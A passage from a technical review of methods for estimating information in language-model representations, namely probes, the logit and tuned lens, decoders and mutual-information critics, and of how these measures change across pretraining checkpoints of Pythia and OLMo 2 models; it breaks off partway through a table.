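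Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. Only someone who can decrypt the message can use that information. Decryption therefore creates usable information, which violates the data processing inequality.

This makes usable information well suited to tracking layers over training. The exact information is the same at every layer and checkpoint, while the usable information rises as the layers make the label easier to read. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error is at most the sum of a term for the predictor family's complexity and a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. If no log-probability exceeds 10 nats in magnitude, the second term is about 0.05 nats for a million samples, at 90 per cent confidence.

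Usable information depends on direction, which the arrow in the notation marks. It may be easy to compute a next-token distribution from a vector but hard to recover the vector from the distribution. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses this dependence on direction for representations in general. An information plane that measures usable information therefore needs two families of predictors, one that predicts Y from Z and another that reconstructs X from Z.

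### What a probe's accuracy leaves out

A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant for each label and applies a softmax. A nonlinear probe first passes the vector through one or more hidden layers. Most studies report accuracy, which can be misleading for both kinds of probe.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this with made-up labels. In the ordinary task, the probe predicts each word's part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

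Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. They estimated this number with an online code.

1. Send the first small block of labels with no prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far. The receiver can train the same one.
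3. Send the next, larger block at a cost of −log₂ q(y|z) bits for each label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the labels have been sent.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally common values. The first 100 take 100 bits to encode. With one layer's vectors, the next 300 take 0.5 bits each and the last 600 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 370 bits. With another layer's vectors, the probe learns more slowly, and the same two blocks take 0.9 and 0.4 bits per label, for a total of 610 bits. If both probes reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels, the layers look equal when compared by accuracy, but the description length is shorter for the first layer because its probe learns faster. Description length still gives a lower bound on mutual information, though a looser one. For the first layer, an average of 0.37 bits per label implies that the vectors carry at least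 about 0.63 bits of information per label.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, with a probe that had two hidden layers.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
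| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took many more bits to send. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but the ranking by description length did not.

Voita and Titov tried a second code that directly counts the description length of the probe's weights and removes neurons the probe does not need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, it reduced the probe for real tags at the embedding layer to 33 and 49 neurons, and the one for random tags to 214 and 137. The two codes gave similar description lengths for the real tags. The online code is easier to use with a working probe, since it only requires repeated training. Their division of the data into blocks required ten probes per layer, but nine of these used at most half of the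 data in total, so all ten processed about as many examples as one probe trained on the full set.

### How strong should a probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe available, because every reduction in loss tightens the bound. They reject the distinction between a probe that extracts the tag from the vector and one that merely learns the task, because a probe can succeed on new text only if the vectors contain information about the tag.

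Hewitt and Liang prefer simpler probes because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the layer's representation. If a large probe succeeds, we don't know how much each contributed.

The argument for strong probes also leads to a result that limits its use. Since a language model's vectors identify the text, Pimentel and colleagues note that they contain the same information about a tag as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore find the same value at every layer. To get something more useful, they compare the vector with a version c(Z) from which they have removed the context, leaving only the identity of the word. The gain,

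I(Z;Y) − I(c(Z);Y),

is the label information that context adds. For parts of speech, the estimate from BERT's vectors was higher than the estimate from word identity in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all of them, but by 12 per cent at most. The true gain cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means that the probe on the full vectors was further from perfect than the one on word identity.

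Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, proved that Hewitt and Liang's random tags and this comparison have the same error, apart from terms that do not affect the choice of probe. In their experiments, the two criteria largely agreed on which probes were best.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) give a third answer in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They argue that a probe meant to measure what the model could use should have the same form as the part of the model that reads the vectors. They built a probe like a single attention head, with new weights, and trained it to recover the tree of grammatical relations in a sentence. English trees contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. A restricted probe, with one matrix where attention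 has two, extracted at most 23 bits. The estimates for an untrained network were far lower.

None of BERT's heads had attention weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. The heads could extract grammatical information, but this doesn't prove that they do, and the model may divide the extraction among several heads.

This last principle is the most useful starting point for a study of checkpoints because it justifies the choice of family without relying on the results. It also avoids the constant value that a perfect probe would find. The researcher has to use the same family at every layer and checkpoint, since otherwise a rise in the curve may come from a better probe.

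### Reading a layer through the model's own output

If the label is the next token, the model already has a predictor of the right form. The logit lens, which researchers first applied to GPT-2 in 2020, normalises a middle layer's vector and multiplies it by the model's output matrix W, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

scores = W · norm(Z_ℓ).

A softmax then gives every token a probability, and the loss on the true next token bounds the label information from below, as with any other probe. Papers often report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 64 is a loss of 6 bits, so if the next token has an entropy of 10 bits, the layer contains at least 4 bits of information about it.

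The logit lens requires no training, but it often underestimates what a layer contains. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it failed to produce plausible predictions before layer 21 in a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. In more than half of the layers of two other models, its top prediction was often the input token. It also consistently favoured some tokens. In most GPT-Neo layers, its average distribution over tokens differed from the final output's by 4 to 5 bits. The final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

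These failures arise because a model can store the same feature in different directions at different layers, and the output matrix fits only the last one. The tuned lens adds a trained translator for each layer, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

scores = W · norm(A_ℓ Z_ℓ + b_ℓ).

With vectors of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a translator's matrix has about 26 million weights, while a separate output matrix for the layer would have 256 million. Belrose and colleagues trained each translator for 250 steps, with about 262,000 tokens per step. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison and much less bias, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

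Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's final output rather than the actual next token, so that it would not learn anything the model had not. Its loss on the true token still gives a valid bound on the label information, but a probe trained on true tokens may extract more. If an early layer makes a fact about the next token easy to read but later layers don't use it, training doesn't reward the tuned lens for extracting it. The tuned lens is better for measuring how far the model's own prediction has formed, and a probe trained on true tokens is better for measuring the label information a linear predictor could use.

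Each checkpoint needs its own translators, because a translator from an earlier checkpoint would make a change in direction look like a loss of information. Translators often work on neighbouring layers with little loss, and those trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, but pretraining changes a model much more than fine-tuning does.

### Reconstructing the text

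For input information, the probe becomes a decoder that tries to recover X from Z, and the same bound applies:

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − cross-entropy of the decoder.

If X is the current token, a linear classifier is enough. If X is the whole context, the decoder has to produce every token from one vector. Badger's reconstruction test used this kind of decoder, and training a transformer to predict the next token barely improved the decoder's accuracy.

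The losses in the same experiment differ more clearly than the accuracies. Badger reports 6.64 nats per token for the untrained transformer and 6.21 for the trained one. Because the decoder reconstructed the same kind of text in both cases, H(X) cancels when we subtract one bound from the other. The decoder could therefore use about 0.62 bits more per token from the trained model, or roughly 300 bits over a 512-token text. Most of this extra information did not change which token the decoder ranked first, so it had little effect on accuracy.

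Badger also reports an entropy ratio, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the loss of a uniform guess. It was 0.26 for the untrained transformer and 0.31 for the trained one. A decoder that learned only token frequencies would also get a positive ratio, so a positive ratio is not evidence that the vector contains anything about the text. Subtracting the loss from H(X) avoids this problem.

Results depend heavily on the length and type of text. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder recovered 34.8 per cent of the tokens in 16-token texts, 11.2 per cent at 64 tokens and 5.3 per cent at 512. From BERT, it recovered 40.2 per cent of the tokens in 16-token web texts and 72.3 per cent in mathematical texts, which are less varied. Results from two checkpoints are comparable only if the decoder, the text and its length are the same.

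### Recovering a layer's own input

A decoder can also try to recover a layer's immediate input instead of the original text, which isolates what that one layer makes hard to read. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine convolutional networks trained to classify images. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. They sampled 40,000 patches for each layer, computed the layer's output for each, and fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the output. On 8,000 further patches they measured

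R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches).

A decoder that recovers every patch perfectly has an R² of 1, and one that always outputs the average patch has an R² of 0. Xu and colleagues showed that R² is a form of usable information when the predictors are linear with Gaussian errors of fixed variance.

In seven of the nine networks, R² started close to 1 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. But in ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, where wide and narrow layers alternate, the correlation between depth and recoverability was weak and not significant.

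Effective compression predicted recoverability more consistently. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated it by counting the directions needed to account for 98 per cent of the variance in a layer's input patches, then dividing by the number of outputs. Its rank correlations with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91, where −1 would mean that R² always falls as effective compression rises. Four layers of ResNet50 show how the two explanations differ. All have 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs, so judging by shape alone, each compresses its input ninefold.

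| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

To measure what training contributes, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones and subtracted the resulting R² from the trained layer's. Across 13 trained models, which included versions of two networks trained on smaller image sets, the average difference ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. It was negative in ten, so the input was usually slightly harder to recover with trained weights than with random ones.

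They then copied one property at a time from the trained weights to the random ones. The singular vectors of a weight matrix are its input and output directions, and its singular values are how strongly it passes on each input direction. Copying the singular vectors raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 models. Copying the singular values lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each neuron is active. In ResNet50, these three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while training as a whole changed recoverability by only −0.003. A difference near zero between a trained and a random layer can therefore result from larger changes that offset one another. No single property explained the difference in every network.

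R² can also rank layers differently from mutual information, because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose an input has one component with variance 100 and ten with variance 1, all independent and Gaussian. One layer passes on only the large component, and another passes on only the ten small ones, each with noise of variance 0.01. R² is higher for the first layer (0.91 versus 0.09), but the second keeps more information about the input (33 bits versus 6.6). When Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained filters with random ones in a Gaussian model of image patches, the two measures disagreed in 6 of 16 cases.

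Nobody has shown that recoverability follows effective compression in language models. A transformer's residual vector has the same width before and after each layer, so effective compression could never exceed 1 and, going by the image results, recovery should be nearly perfect at every layer. Any differences in recovery would have to come from inside the layers, for example where the feed-forward network reduces its wide hidden vector to the residual width.

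### Critics that score pairs

Another family of methods estimates mutual information without predicting X or Y. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *MINE*, trained a neural network T, called the critic, to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. A matched pair is a text and its own vector, and a mismatched pair is a text and the vector of another text. The method relies on a bound by Donsker and Varadhan:

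I(X;Z) ≥ E_matched[T(x,z)] − ln E_mismatched[exp T(x,z)],

where E is an average over pairs of the stated kind. Training adjusts the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The best critic, as *ML-PWS* (2025) sets out in a review of these estimators, returns ln[p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))], which is how much more often the pair occurs than it would by chance.

Suppose four texts are equally likely and each has its own vector. If we pair texts and vectors at random, a quarter of the pairs match by chance. A critic that scores matches 3 and other pairs 0 yields 3 − ln(0.25 e³ + 0.75), or 1.25 nats. The best critic scores matches ln 4 and other pairs a very large negative number. It yields ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which equals the true value of 2 bits.

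The second term is hard to estimate because, with long contexts, accidental matches are so rare that a sample will contain none. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) works through the consequence. If a sample has 10,000 pairs of each kind, and the critic gives 50 to every matched pair and 0 to every mismatched pair, the estimate is 50 nats. But accidental matches could make up one in 10,000 of all random pairs and still have a good chance of not appearing in the sample. The second term would then be about 50 − ln 10,000, and the bound would be only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A cautious estimate can't be higher than that, because the sample has no data on events that rare.

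They proved that this limit does not depend on the critic. If a lower bound on a Kullback–Leibler divergence holds with high confidence for every distribution and uses N samples from the reference distribution, it will almost always be at most ln N. For mutual information estimated entirely from N pairs, their general theorem gives a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats, or 23.4 nats for 10,000 pairs. Even under this limit, certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion pairs. They also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

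An estimator can return larger values, but without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on Gaussian data with known mutual information, using batches of 128 pairs. They used the true value to choose each method's settings, so the results are better than a researcher could expect in practice.

| True information (nats) | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | Contrastive | Difference of entropies |
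|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The contrastive method trains the critic to pick the true partner out of the batch, so its estimate can never exceed ln 128, or 4.85. The first two columns understate the problem, since both methods were unstable and often gave wildly wrong values in other runs. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) describes later variants, such as SMILE, that change the training or the final estimate to make it more robust, but the theorem still applies to them.

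The method in the last column trains one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Z, then subtracts the second loss from the first. This is the reconstruction method with a trained model's loss in place of H(X). The estimate was about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for the same articles in shuffled pairs. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because either model may be far from perfect. But each loss converges quickly, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

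For long contexts, the total number of bits in a layer remains uncertain, but the difference between two layers' usable information can be measured well because H(X) cancels. The limit matters less for next-token labels, since a label entropy of 10 bits (6.9 nats) is below the limit for 10,000 samples.

Critic-based estimates can also mislead comparisons between layers. Mutual information does not change when a layer rotates or rescales its vectors, but *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) points out that neural estimates of it may. A difference between two layers' estimates could then mean only that the critic learned more easily from one of them. For most layer-by-layer work, a probe or decoder is safer because its family of predictors is at least explicit.

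### Controls

A trained predictor can fail in ways that produce smooth and plausible curves, so every measurement needs some comparisons.

**Shuffled labels.** This control trains the same probe after randomly assigning the labels to vectors. On new text, the bound should be zero or slightly negative. If it is clearly positive, information has leaked between the training and test data, or the baseline is wrong. Spiridonov and colleagues ran this control with nonlinear decoders and required an R² below 0.1 in at least 90 per cent of cases, but only 58 per cent met that limit. A decoder can learn only the average patch from shuffled pairs, so part of the measured R² in the failing cases may not depend on the layer's output. They therefore relied on linear decoders and on differences between encoders, and treated effects below about 0.01 as too small to interpret. The overall effect of training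 in ResNet50 is below that threshold.

A control that shuffles all the labels together can also be too easy to beat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when transplanted into another run. Early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat it, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

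Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word a random tag, tests something else. Any probe can easily predict these tags from a vector that identifies the word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74 per cent on random tags and so appeared to be the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had found it the most selective. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means only that we cannot tell whether the probe relied on the property of interest.

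A **random encoder** control runs the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. In Voita and Titov's tests, part-of-speech probes reached 97.8 per cent accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 per cent when the weights above the embeddings were random. The description lengths differed much more, at 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one. If a trained and a random network give the same result, the probe is probably using word identity or some other property that the design preserves without training. Suites that include the untrained checkpoint, such as Pythia, provide this control at step 0.

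The held-out data should come from different documents than the training data, not just different positions in the same documents, because neighbouring vectors share most of their context. A training loss far below the test loss indicates overfitting. If this gap widens at later checkpoints, a fall in the estimated information may mean that the probe needs more data rather than that the layer has lost information.

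The measurement should be repeated with a linear probe and at least two larger ones. The estimates should rise or level off as the probe grows, and a fall on new text is a sign of overfitting or poor training. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the linear decoder with their widest one, R² kept rising in many strongly compressing layers, but the sign of the difference between trained and random weights stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases. If the ranking of two checkpoints reverses as the probe grows, the later checkpoint has made the information easier for some probes to use and harder for others, rather than simply gaining or losing information.

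## Following a model through its pretraining checkpoints

The size of an estimate depends on the estimator's settings, so a series of checkpoints measured with the same settings is more useful than any single value. The published series show rapid change in the first few billion tokens of training. Whether the representations contract later depends on the model and sometimes on the measure.

### Setting up the series

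1. Choose a model family with public checkpoints, such as Pythia, OLMo 2 or SmolLM2, and convert training steps to tokens. A step is about 2 million tokens in Pythia and about 4 million in OLMo 2 7B, so the same step number marks different amounts of training.
2. Space the checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale and include the untrained model.
3. Run the same texts through every checkpoint and sample the same positions.
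4. Keep the estimator fixed. For soft entropy, draw one set of reference points and reuse it. Trained probes are different: fit a new probe at each checkpoint, but always from the same family and with the same amount of data.
5. Record every layer separately. If one layer's estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.10 while another's falls from 0.15 to 0.10, their average stays at 0.10.
6. Repeat the whole series with new texts and new reference points to get error bars.

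*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) computes error bars by resampling 96 documents at each checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, and most are smaller than the plotted points. These error bars reflect the choice of documents, but not the differences between training runs of the same design. Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, addresses those differences by measuring five Pythia models with 410 million parameters each.

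To compare two checkpoints, it is better to resample the documents and compute the difference on each resample than to check whether their error bars overlap. Some documents have high values at every checkpoint, and taking the difference cancels this variation between documents.

### What late-starting checkpoints hide

Within the first 1,000 steps, the representations of the five Pythia models in Conklin's thesis compressed quickly and then expanded as they came to reflect the current token. In the long phase that followed, they took on more information about context, and their overall entropy fell late in training. The thesis also covers a set of masked-prediction models, but their early checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to show the initial changes.

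Starting a series of checkpoints late can change the number of phases it shows. If the representations compress, expand and compress again, a series that starts at the low point shows only expansion and compression, the two phases that the information bottleneck theory predicts, while one that starts at the peak shows only compression.

If researchers don't measure the untrained model, they also can't tell how much of the first value they record comes from training. Residual connections carry each token's embedding to later layers even when the weights are random, so the untrained model's vectors already reflect the current token.

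The checkpoints that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses illustrate the differences between families.

| Model | Untrained version | First trained checkpoints used |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Yes | Steps 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| GPT-2 Small | Yes | Steps 10, 50, 100, 150 |
| OLMo 3 | Yes | Steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | No | Steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 |

OLMo 2 7B has seen about 4 billion tokens by step 1,000, while Pythia reaches that count at about step 2,000. Early training is even harder to study in the Ettin models, whose checkpoints are 8 to 9 billion tokens apart. They have no logarithmically spaced early checkpoints, according to *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026).

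### Expansion and compression in OLMo 2

Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of C4, a broad crawl of the web, through the checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They estimated input and label information with soft entropy, averaged the entropies over all layers, and plotted one point per checkpoint. The paper's experiments took about 3,600 hours in total on H100 processors.

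The 7B model first gained label information, then slowly lost input information over most of pretraining. During this second phase, the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z), which Conklin and colleagues call optimality, moved towards 1. The 32B model followed a similar path.

The change of direction came roughly when the 7B model's loss on C4 began to level off. This resembles the 2017 experiment, where compression began once the training error was low. But a language model usually sees each text only once, and its loss keeps falling slowly instead of reaching a minimum. The loss is nearly flat for most of a long run, so almost any slow change would coincide with that stretch. The timing is therefore weak evidence that low loss causes compression.

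The 1B model completed the expansion but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the line where the two quantities are equal. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

The effect of model size was reversed in Pythia. The 1.4B model expanded and then compressed, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. The paper attributes this to the amount of data. Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, 7.5 per cent of what OLMo 2 1B saw, so the 6.9B model was probably undertrained. The 1.7B SmolLM2 model behaved much like OLMo 2 1B. The smaller SmolLM2 models, with about 100 and 400 million parameters, showed little compression, but their checkpoints also start late.

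Dividing training tokens by parameters puts the results in order.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Course after the early expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | about 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | about 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 570 | Compresses and approaches the line |
| OLMo 2 1B | about 4,000 | Oscillates and drifts away from the line |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | about 6,500 | Compresses somewhat but does not approach the line |

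Together, the two explanations imply that a model compresses well only if it has had enough training but not too much data for its size. Five models are too few to establish this, especially since the families also differ in their data and training methods. OLMo 2 1B's checkpoints offer a better test, because the model passed 210 tokens per parameter about 5 per cent of the way through its training. If the ratio of tokens to parameters alone determined the outcome, the model should have compressed around that point before drifting away.

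Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases in the 7B model's path when they halved the number of reference points, and when they replaced C4 with Tulu, a collection of post-training data, or with questions from MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. The estimates were higher on Tulu and MMLU, perhaps because these texts cover narrower domains.

Another check changed how the estimate weights tokens. Normally each token counts in proportion to its frequency, so a few common words could produce the whole curve. When every distinct token counted equally, all three OLMo 2 models still expanded and then compressed. These checks make it unlikely that the two phases come from a single data set or from the most common words. They do not rule out effects from the estimator's temperature, the average over layers or the number of examples per n-gram.

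### Is the compression optimal?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that models approach optimal compression during pretraining. Their bound on optimal compression is the diagonal of the information plane, I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y), which is generally looser than the true frontier.

A small example shows how much looser the line is than the true frontier. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label Y equal X 90 per cent of the time. A full copy of X has 1 bit of input information and 0.53 bits of label information, so its ratio of label to input information is 0.53. The best representation with half a bit of input information reaches a ratio of 0.61, and no representation can exceed 0.64. Even the best possible encoder therefore looks far from optimal when compared with the line. The next token in a text is also uncertain, so the true frontier for language should lie below the line too.

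Conklin and colleagues assume that the frontier follows the line until a representation has captured all the label information in the input, and they argue that language models are far from that point. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the frontier levelled off at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while no open model had more than 0.15 of current-token information. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the 0.7 comes from counting token pairs in 300,000 sentences and the 0.15 from soft entropy, which can be far below the exact information. The example above also shows that the frontier can lie below the line from the start.

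The data processing inequality guarantees that a layer has no more information about the label than about the *whole* context, but this limit need not hold when X is only the last one or three tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The first two are independent and the third repeats the first. At the second position, a vector that stores only the first token has 0 bits of information about the current token and 1 bit about the next, so its point is above the line. Conklin and colleagues attribute the four-token estimates that cross the line to sparse data, but with short windows even exact values could cross it.

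Averaging over layers can then place a model on the line when none of its layers is there. Early layers tend to reflect the current token and late layers the next one:

| | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Late layer | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

Rare n-grams also push the ratio towards 1, because windows that occur only once add equally to both estimates. Suppose that 60 per cent of positions have windows like this on both sides, and that each contributes 1 unit to both estimates. The other 40 per cent contribute 0.5 units of input information and 0.25 of label information, a ratio of 0.5. The estimates for the whole text are then

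I(X;Z) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and I(Z;Y) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7,

and the ratio rises to 0.875.

Conklin and colleagues compare the three OLMo 2 sizes using three-token windows, where this problem is already likely to matter. They report no control with shuffled n-gram groups. If a shuffled trajectory also approached the line, approaching it would not be evidence of optimal compression.

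The one-token results for the 7B model are the most reliable because most tokens occur many times in the sample. Late in training, the layers lose information about the input while keeping about the same amount of information about the label. As far as the estimator can resolve, this is the kind of compression the theory describes. It can't be called "optimal" without a frontier to compare it with, and nobody has computed one for these models.

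### Three phases in the spectrum

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured a simpler quantity, the number of directions the vectors use. At successive checkpoints, they took the last layer's vector at the last token of each of 15,000 web texts of at most 512 tokens and computed the covariance matrix of these vectors. They derived the effective rank and a decay rate α from the matrix's eigenvalues. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), the second direction has half the variance of the first when α = 1 and a quarter when α = 2, so a larger α means that fewer directions dominate.

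In OLMo 2 and Pythia models, the loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank changed direction twice.

- In the **warmup** phase, while the learning rate was still rising, the effective rank collapsed. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B produced repetitive text unrelated to the prompt.
- In the **entropy-seeking** phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold.
- In the **compression-seeking** phase, variance concentrated again in the leading directions and the effective rank fell.

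OLMo 2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in pretraining, so there may be more than three phases. The pattern held for Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It also held in intermediate layers and with different numbers of texts, text lengths and data sets.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* reports a similar curve for a different measure of dimension in the later half of Pythia-1.4B's layers. The measure dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. The paper also places a boundary between two regimes of the model at training steps 256 to 512.

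A model with a lower effective rank can still use information in its weaker directions, which have little variance and so hardly count towards effective rank. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B's final vectors, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 83.8 to 22.5 per cent, about the level of guessing. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9 per cent.

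#### The link with n-grams

Li and colleagues compared each Pythia checkpoint with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training corpus and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the run was at most four tokens long in 72 per cent of cases, so the ∞-gram model is mainly a record of short phrases.

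The rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct answers rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. TriviaQA accuracy rose sharply at about that point, so most of its improvement came during the compression-seeking phase. SciQ accuracy improved throughout both phases.

Li and colleagues call the correlation "distributional memorization". It measures agreement with phrase frequencies, not the ability to recite training text. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. Many things change between early and late checkpoints, so the timing alone can't show that expansion causes a model to learn n-grams.

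#### Why the rank might rise and fall

A toy model provides a possible mechanism. It maps each input to a feature vector f with a linear layer, multiplies f by a matrix W to get a score for each class, and learns by gradient descent on the same cross-entropy loss as a language model. If A is the matrix of errors, meaning predicted probabilities minus correct ones, then

df/dt = −ηAWᵀ and dW/dt = −ηfᵀA.

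The features therefore change in proportion to W, and W in proportion to the features. If the two start out balanced, each singular value σ_k changes at a rate

|dσ_k/dt| = η|g_k|σ_k,

where g_k measures how well the remaining errors line up with direction k. Directions that are already strong tend to grow faster.

In simulations, the model first separated the common classes, and the effective rank rose. Later it began to separate the rare classes, but it had fewer dimensions than classes, so it had to reuse existing directions. The strongest direction grew most, so the effective rank fell. Language models also have skewed token frequencies and far fewer dimensions than vocabulary items.

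When Li and colleagues made the classes equally common, or gave the model three dimensions for four classes, the effective rank rose but did not fall afterwards. It also rose and then levelled off when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error. Compression in the toy model therefore depends on all three conditions.

The equation produces compression only if the dominant direction also has a larger g_k. If g_k were the same in every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same factor and the effective rank would stay constant. The dominant direction did have a larger g_k in the simulation, but this does not follow from the theorem. The derivation also assumes that training on one input leaves the outputs for all others unchanged, which is unrealistic for text. The toy model shows that the loss and the data can produce such phases without any pressure to discard input information,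 but it does not show that this happens in a transformer.

#### After pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked the same measures through the post-training of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model built on Llama 3.1. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, steadily raised the effective rank. So did direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it.

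The last stage also made the model's answers less varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model did better after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before them when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, although one training run is not enough to establish that the lower rank causes the loss of variety.

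Conklin and colleagues found that post-training could increase information about human preferences while barely changing the estimated input information. The increase was consistent in Llama models and Gemma 3, but not in earlier Gemma releases. A stage of training can therefore change which directions the vectors use, and how well they separate preferred from rejected text, without changing the input estimate much.

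### How quickly a prompt fades

Conklin and colleagues' windows extend at most four tokens back. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much longer a trace of earlier text lasts.

Xiang ran pairs of different prompts through the model, with the same human-written continuation after both prompts in a pair. At any position in the continuation, the difference between the two hidden states can come only from the prompts. Xiang averaged this difference over windows of 16 tokens and over eight continuations per pair, and measured it relative to how much the hidden states vary between continuations. The difference falls roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt. Over a hundredfold increase in distance, it falls to 19 per cent of its initial size if α = 0.36 and to 5 per cent if α = 0.66.

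The prompts were 400 pairs from public text collections. Some pairs differed in one word, and others were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. Xiang ran the same pairs through eight checkpoints of Pythia-160m, seven of which appear here with their values of α.

| Step | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
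| 256 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
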